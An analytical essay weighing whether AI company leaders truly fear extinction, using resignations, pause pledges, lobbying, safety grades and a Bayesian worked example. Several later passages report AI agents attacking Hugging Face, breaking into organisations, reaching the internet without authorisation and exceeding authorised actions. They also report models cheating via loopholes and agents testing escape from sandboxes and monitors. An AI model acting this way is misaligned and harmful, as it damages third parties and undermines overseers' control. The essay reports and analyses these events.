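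When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, or lose shares that had already vested. He refused, although the shares were worth about $1.7 million and, by his account, made up roughly 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the threat and he kept the shares. His refusal is stronger evidence of his beliefs than an ordinary resignation would be, because he was already leaving and stood to gain only the freedom to speak. Someone who thought the company harmless would have had little use for that freedom, unless he objected to such agreements on principle.

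Other departures are harder to interpret. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* groups Turner with people who quit over fears of doom, but it also reports that he left DeepMind after the company signed a Pentagon deal that permitted "killer drones". He may well believe that AI could kill everyone but have resigned for a different reason.

### Pensions, shelters and pledges

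Soares, who runs a research institute and does not build AI systems, has said that he saves nothing for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. His estimate of the danger is far above 10%, and the right amount to save depends heavily on the estimate. A 10% chance of extinction in the next decade reduces the expected value of a payment due at the end of the decade by only 10%. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, a payment due in thirty years would lose about 27% of its expected value. Someone with Hubinger's estimate should therefore still pay into a pension, though perhaps a slightly smaller one.

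An empty pension account would also be ambiguous, because a person who expects AI to make everyone rich has as little reason to save as one who expects it to kill everyone. Large mortgages and early retirement are ambiguous for the same reason. Having children is also weak evidence of what someone believes. Altman became a father in 2025, but someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% still thinks survival is far more likely, and may want children very much. Most stories about AI workers who have stopped saving or put off having families name nobody and are best treated as rumour.

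Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land on the Californian coast. An attack by AI was among the disasters he had in mind. He has since said that none of it would help if AGI went wrong. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her 2025 book *Empire of AI* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, talked in 2023 of building a bunker before the company released AGI. Her account relies on colleagues' memories, and the bunker was apparently meant to protect the scientists from the struggle over the technology. Coxon told the BBC that some AI workers were "considering buying land" because they feared instability, but he didn't name them, and people can consider buying land without spending any money.

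Land and bunkers protect their owners from riots, wars and some epidemics, but hardly at all from a superintelligence trying to kill everyone. A developer who buys land or a bunker is probably afraid of disorder that people can survive. Rich people also buy them for many other reasons. Zuckerberg, who thought fear of an AI takeover was hysterical, has an underground shelter on his estate in Hawaii. He compares the shelter to a basement.

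Developers' financial promises are better evidence of how much they want money than of how much they fear AI. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, though he turned out to have a small indirect stake through an investment fund. These facts make it less likely that the founders are risking their lives simply for money. But a founder with $10 billion who gives away 80% still has $2 billion, more than most people could spend, and can still gain fame and power. The pledge also isn't evidence of a founder's p(doom), since a generous person would make it whether they expected AI to go well or end in disaster.

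### Who leaves, who stays and who answers surveys

People who resign in public are likely to be more frightened than their colleagues, or more willing to say so, so they are not a representative sample. Neither are the colleagues who stay. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed proper government oversight. Both men take the danger seriously, and they seem to differ mainly over where they can do some good. Irving goes further than most insiders in thinking the companies exaggerate how much competition forces them to continue, and that they could simply stop on their own.

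Selection might also explain Marks's remark about seniority. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI out of concern about safety and hired people who shared it, so many of the company's most senior employees hold their positions because they were worried early. Another possible explanation is that senior staff worry more because they see the newest models first.

Palisade has published 12 of its 22 interviews and says they are not representative. It found interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented. A proper survey of AI lab employees would be much more informative, but the existing surveys are limited. Conjecture, a small company founded to work on AI safety, polled its own staff about extinction in April 2023 and received 23 responses, too few and from too unusual a workplace to represent the industry. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in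 AI, has invited staff at six frontier developers to answer an anonymous survey about their concerns. It has promised to publish a report but will not compare the companies.

Surveys of AI researchers in general reach far more people, most of whom have never worked for a frontier developer. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10% and the average 18%. Only about a tenth of the researchers it contacted replied (1,489 people), and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to respond. Compared with these answers, the figures that AI executives give are fairly ordinary for their profession.

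RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked 3,718 researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% mentioned existential risk, and the share was the same in industry as in universities. This survey and the previous one questioned different people, so their results are only loosely comparable. Still, it seems that many researchers would give extinction a one-in-ten chance if asked for a number, but would not otherwise bring it up.

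## What the companies have done

Frontier developers regularly make choices that lose them time or money, which are harder to fake than an executive's tone in an interview. These choices still need interpreting, because people with quite different beliefs often do the same thing.

Five explanations could account for an executive who calls AI deadly and keeps building it. First, the executive may privately think the danger is slight and talk about it for effect. Second, the executive may believe in the technology's power without fearing it, like Masayoshi Son, who expects superintelligence soon and expects it to be good for him. Third, the executive may be frightened but convinced that holding back alone would achieve nothing. Fourth, a frightened executive may stay at the frontier to be able to stop, or to stop others, at a decisive moment. Fifth, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, the executive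 may give a sincere estimate of the danger without ever having really taken it in.

The table shows how a company would tend to behave if its leaders fitted each description.

| | Precautions that cost no speed | When well ahead | When a rival offers to slow down | After its own accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Takes those that customers or regulators reward | Presses on | Agrees in public, resists binding rules | Repairs the fault and resumes |
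| Belief without fear | Takes those that protect the product | Presses on | Declines, since delay postpones the benefits | Repairs the fault and resumes |
| Fear under competition | Takes nearly all | Slows down | Accepts, and asks for ways to check | Stops briefly and asks rivals to stop too |
| Fear with options kept open | Takes nearly all, and decides in advance when to stop | Slows down and uses the lead for safety work | Accepts, and helps to make it binding | Considers whether this is the moment to stop |
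| Unfelt belief | Misses many | Presses on from habit | Agrees, with little follow-up | Becomes much more careful, though its estimate hardly changes |

Most of what companies do falls outside these columns and does little to show which explanation is right, because all five kinds of company would release profitable models, hire safety researchers and publish reports. A company's conduct may also fit two rows at once, since its chief executive may be frightened while its investors are not.

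### How much one act should change an observer's mind

Suppose an observer thinks all five explanations equally likely, at 20% each, and then learns that a company has weakened a promise to pause. Almost any company under pressure might do that, but one that is keeping its options open has the most use for such a promise. Suppose, then, that the chance of weakening it is 60% for that kind of company and 80% for each of the others. Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each starting figure by the matching chance and divides by the total. The probability that the company is keeping its options open falls from 20% to about 16% (20% × 60% = 12%, divided by a total of 76%).

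Suppose the same company stops training for several months, although it has had no accident, no law requires it to stop, and its rivals continue. Few companies would do this, but a frightened one that is looking for the right time to act is much more likely to do so than one that sees no danger.

| | Chance of weakening the pledge | Observer's belief afterwards | Chance of a costly pause alone | Observer's belief after both |
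|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | 80% | 21% | 2% | 7% |
| Belief without fear | 80% | 21% | 2% | 7% |
| Fear under competition | 80% | 21% | 5% | 17% |
| Fear with options kept open | 60% | 16% | 20% | 52% |
| Unfelt belief | 80% | 21% | 5% | 17% |

The two explanations that involve real fear start with a combined probability of 40%. The weakened pledge lowers it to 37%, and the pause then raises it to 69%. The chances are invented, but the result depends only on the ratios between them. However alarming or admirable an act looks, it is almost no evidence of whether a company is afraid if frightened and unfrightened companies are about equally likely to do it.

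A pause after an embarrassing accident is much weaker evidence than an unprompted pause. If 40% of companies that feared nothing would pause after such an accident, and 50% or 60% of the others would, depending on the explanation, then an observer who initially gave each explanation a 20% probability would give none of them more than 24% after seeing the pause.

### Promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to PC Gamer, the company accepted that the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its safety procedures. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that has no such requirement.

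Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk of them helping someone make a weapon was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave an ambiguous result, and by the time such trials ended, there were stronger models. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that the most capable models would need. A RAND report had described security against the best-equipped states as "currently not possible".

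Another reason is the familiar excuse about rivals. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reports that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

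Someone who was truly frightened could give all these reasons. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice, which could equally be foresight or a company removing an inconvenient constraint. It is also odd for a frightened person to want weaker rules because they are unsure whether a model is dangerous. However, Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the new version lowered none of the existing protections. The new version also added duties, such as publishing a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months.

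Anthropic retained a narrower promise about what it would do if it were well ahead. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise for when all its closest competitors have strong safety measures. One would expect these promises from a company that fears the danger but is under competitive pressure, since they apply when competition is no longer an excuse for going ahead.

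They are also easy to make, because the first of them may never take effect. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a reasonable cost, or if AI's own contribution has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027* reports an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's comparison differs slightly from the policy's, but it suggests that the threshold may be close. The required lead is harder to achieve, because Amodei says that the best American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore cross the threshold without having to delay.

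Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what people thought it had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an employee defends the change. He or she notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if others made no similar commitments, but admits that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some now think no lab's safety promises are worth anything.

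That loss of trust matters more than the loss of the clause itself. Restraint in a stag hunt depends on trust, so a frightened company should highly value its reputation for keeping promises, even when they become inconvenient.

OpenAI had already given itself an exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It commits to first confirming that the danger has really changed, and to publicly announcing any adjustment. A company whose leaders expected to die if anyone made a serious mistake would gain little by adding its own mistake to a rival's, unless they thought falling behind was also very dangerous. But if the rival's release had already made some harm unavoidable, extra safeguards against that harm would achieve little, and the clause would be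 reasonable.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases with conditions about competitors. The leaders of these companies say very different things about extinction, so the shared retreat is weak evidence of what any of them believes, and competition explains it well enough.

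Lobbying is better evidence of what a company believes than a weakened pledge, because a law would also bind its rivals. A company that is frightened but cannot stop alone should want such a law. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements with their conduct. It lists Anthropic's efforts to weaken testing and enforcement in California and OpenAI's efforts to reduce regulation in the European Union. ControlAI campaigns against the companies and selects the contradictions that suit its case. But according to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores made the same complaint in September 2026, when OpenAI's staff were calling for restraint. He pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits.

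A company might oppose a state bill because it is badly drafted, or because the company would prefer one national law to fifty state laws. But outside audits would delay a careful company very little and would slow its careless rivals more. Someone who feared for their life and blamed the race between AI companies would need a good reason to oppose such audits.

### Do frightened leaders run safer companies?

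If fear makes people careful, the companies whose leaders express the most fear should take the most precautions. The Future of Life Institute's index is a rough test of this. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and a questionnaire, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. The table combines the previous edition's ranks, as reported by Fortune (2025), with scores from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

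| Company | What its leader has said about the danger | Rank, December 2025 | Rank, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: 25% chance of things going very badly | 1 | 1 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Altman: still the greatest threat to mankind's existence | 2 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: serious, but gives no number | 3 | 3 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: fear of a takeover is "hysterical" | 6 | 4 | Below 2.01 |
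| xAI | Musk: 10–20% chance of annihilation | 4 | 7 | 0.65 |

If xAI is excluded, ranking the companies by how much their leaders fear AI gives exactly the same order as ranking them by safety. Most of the pattern disappears when xAI is included. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive, but the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. In one half-year, xAI fell three places in the safety ranking, while Meta, whose chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has mocked the same fears, rose two.

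Ranking the five leaders by how much danger they profess (Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Zuckerberg) gives a rank correlation of 0.4 with their companies' July grades, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A random order would match at least that well about one time in four. The comparison can't show that frightened leaders make companies safer, and Musk's case shows that professed fear is not enough to do so.

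The grades are open to dispute. The institute has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the institute's reviewers share that concern. Such a panel may reward companies that use its vocabulary, so companies that profess more fear could get better grades even if their practices were no safer. xAI did not answer the questionnaire, so the reviewers had less information about it. eWeek also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves.

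Tests of the models rank the companies differently. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan published results on how often models cheat by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two larger Google models were the best at resisting hidden instructions from attackers, with Anthropic's close behind. xAI does badly on both the index and the cheating test, while the order of the other companies depends on the measure. A model that doesn't cheat is also a better product, so a company could have a low rate without anyone there fearing death from AI.

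The index is more useful for identifying precautions that companies have left out and that its reviewers think would take relatively modest effort. The reviewers ask OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its internal safety advisory group, and to assess a model's dangers before its own staff use it widely rather than after. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the consent of top executives. They want Anthropic to replace vague thresholds with numbers, Meta to stop enforcing an agreement that discourages criticism, and xAI to link its danger thresholds to its release decisions, which are not yet connected.

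Most of these changes would slow a company down little or not at all, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving them out. No company scored above C− for its plans to keep control of a superintelligence, and in the previous edition every company got a D or an F. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against both explanations that involve real fear, and for unfelt belief or disbelief. A chief executive may keep the right to overrule a committee because he is afraid and trusts his own judgement about danger more than the committee's. No company has shown that a numerical threshold would catch the most dangerous models, either. But it is hard to see why people who expect a one-in-four chance of disaster would leave well-known gaps open for years when they could close them with little delay.

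Markets do little to close such gaps. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing, whose managers played down a flaw that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths. Both remained among the largest companies in their industries. The essay adds that people praise Anthropic because they compare it with other AI companies, and that no company in an ordinary industry would be praised for endangering billions of people slightly less than its competitors do. The index partly supports this, since its best grade is a C+.

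### Accidents and what followed them

In 2026 AI models first caused significant trouble outside their developers' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. At the end of that month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The companies then held back in several ways.

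| What the company did | When it became public | How long it lasted | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | 18 August | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | 31 August | Several weeks | The break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | By 25 September | 11 days | A research model's unauthorised access to the internet |
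| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | A successor was out by 19 November | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model | 30 November | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The August pause came more than a month after an outside company was harmed. Heath reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing the model it had been preparing, GPT-6 Astra, to customers. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Within three weeks of the release, OpenAI had paused again.

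The second pause was broader, and OpenAI used it to test its own defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. OpenAI made this public on 23 October, three weeks after resuming training. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

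Even a very small fear of death can justify an 11-day pause. The patient, selfish developer with no rivals should welcome one if they think the repairs would cut their risk of dying by more than about 0.01 percentage points. A developer that thought extinction impossible might also have paused, because agents that escape and attack strangers are defective products and create legal risk. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that it feared extinction, though a refusal to pause would have been strong evidence that it did not.

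Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly stronger evidence, because OpenAI acted before customers had the model. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a planned October release and may have lost some sales. Any loss was brief, since Zvi, in *AI #195*, mentions GPT-6.2 Astra as already available on 19 November, less than eight weeks later. Besides, business customers would complain about a model that exceeds its instructions.

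Government pressure is another possible reason for caution. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government had asked it to, and the Commerce Department's order in June had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market. After that summer, a company could reasonably expect officials to step in if it did not restrain itself. thezvi observes that Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

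Amodei's published estimate of the danger had barely moved in three years, yet in September, after the accidents, he went from thinking that a slowdown made little sense to calling for one. We would expect this if he had believed in the danger without feeling it. His essay offers a more flattering explanation. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. If so, he had learned something about when the danger might arrive, and it was sensible to act on that even if his overall estimate stayed the same. He also asked every company to behave as if the accident had been its own, and Anthropic had already had one by then.

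### A delay that no accident forced

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he wanted to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

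This delay is the closest any company has reportedly come to the costly unilateral pause in the Bayesian example. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that make its models more capable. Amodei called six weeks substantial in a race where the leading American companies are a few months apart. His rivals did not wait. Freedom Bunker, in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Anthropic, counts four frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

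Amodei also has a personal reason to dislike delay. He wrote in September that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Six weeks is a short time, but he evidently doesn't think medical progress can be delayed indefinitely.

One of several less flattering readings of the delay is that Anthropic wanted to protect its share sale. Its shares began trading on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later, too late for the news to lower the price at which the company sold its shares. It was also too late to raise that price, so he was not using the news to impress buyers in the offering. A wish to protect the sale would explain the date of the announcement better than it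 explains the delay.

Much of the work would also pay for itself. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which it had good commercial reasons to do because its main asset is a set of files that thieves can copy. The delay leaves its existing models on sale, so it affects only future revenue. Training runs often start late for technical reasons, and an executive whose schedule was slipping might well prefer to describe the delay as caution. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic had put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better. That would cost much more than a late training run, but the claim needs a better source.

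These doubts make the delay weaker evidence than the imaginary pause of several months. Suppose the chance of such a delay was 30% for a company keeping its options open, 15% for one with fear under competition or unfelt belief, and 10% for one that feared nothing. An observer who had already allowed for the weakened pledge would then raise the combined probability of the two explanations that involve fear from 37% to 52%, compared with 69% in the example. The estimate would rise further if Anthropic extended the delay while Google pulled ahead.

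Six weeks is also much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped in September to gain for safety research. He still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. A company that feared AI but faced competition would do a little alone and ask everyone else to join in the rest. A cynic could say that a company would do the same if it wanted credit for restraint while giving up as little as possible.

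### Who accepted the offer to slow down

The employees who signed the July letter risked little, since they did not ask their own employers to stop. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and proposed three steps to rivals. The first was to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic did without waiting for anyone else. The other two were common limits among companies in democracies and an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes one form the limits could take. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, it would have to pass a checkpoint, with evidence of particular safety properties, before its developer could develop it further or release it.

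Altman's promise to admit evaluators too was easy to make, and so was Musk's reply, "Dario is right", which the news agency ANI reported. Altman had at least promised to do something, and in early December Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form of" embedded evaluators. Musk's reply didn't commit xAI to anything, and he hasn't committed to many of the precautions on the reviewers' list either.

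Hassabis also supported the plan, and Google then released its four models. These actions are consistent if he thinks no company can slow down by itself, as Semafor reports he and Amodei both suggested earlier in the year. But that makes it hard to tell whether his support is more than politeness. If Google were only waiting for the others, it would probably press for a date, a limit and a way to check. OpenAI has so far done more of this than Google, through Pachocki's proposal for a common measure of capability.

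Zuckerberg, who has long dismissed the fear of an AI takeover, turned down the offer to slow. ETV Bharat reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His refusal fits his stated beliefs, but the delay shows that ordinary worries about misuse, security and reputation are enough to make a company postpone a release. A similar delay by a company whose leader does fear a takeover therefore can't be attributed to that fear without further evidence.

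So far, the companies have adopted only the part of Amodei's plan that doesn't slow anyone down. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and in late September the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that recommends similar steps across the industry. Companies have not agreed to any common limit on capability or speed, and the US government has refused to ask for one.

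A binding limit would require something like the law Amodei proposed in November. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a company that makes AI videos, objected that such rules let established companies shut out newcomers, and that Amodei had not considered who would restrain the regulators. Both objections may be right about the law, but they are less persuasive as an account of Amodei's motives, because he wants the limits to apply to frontier developers, and few companies would have to slow down more than his own.
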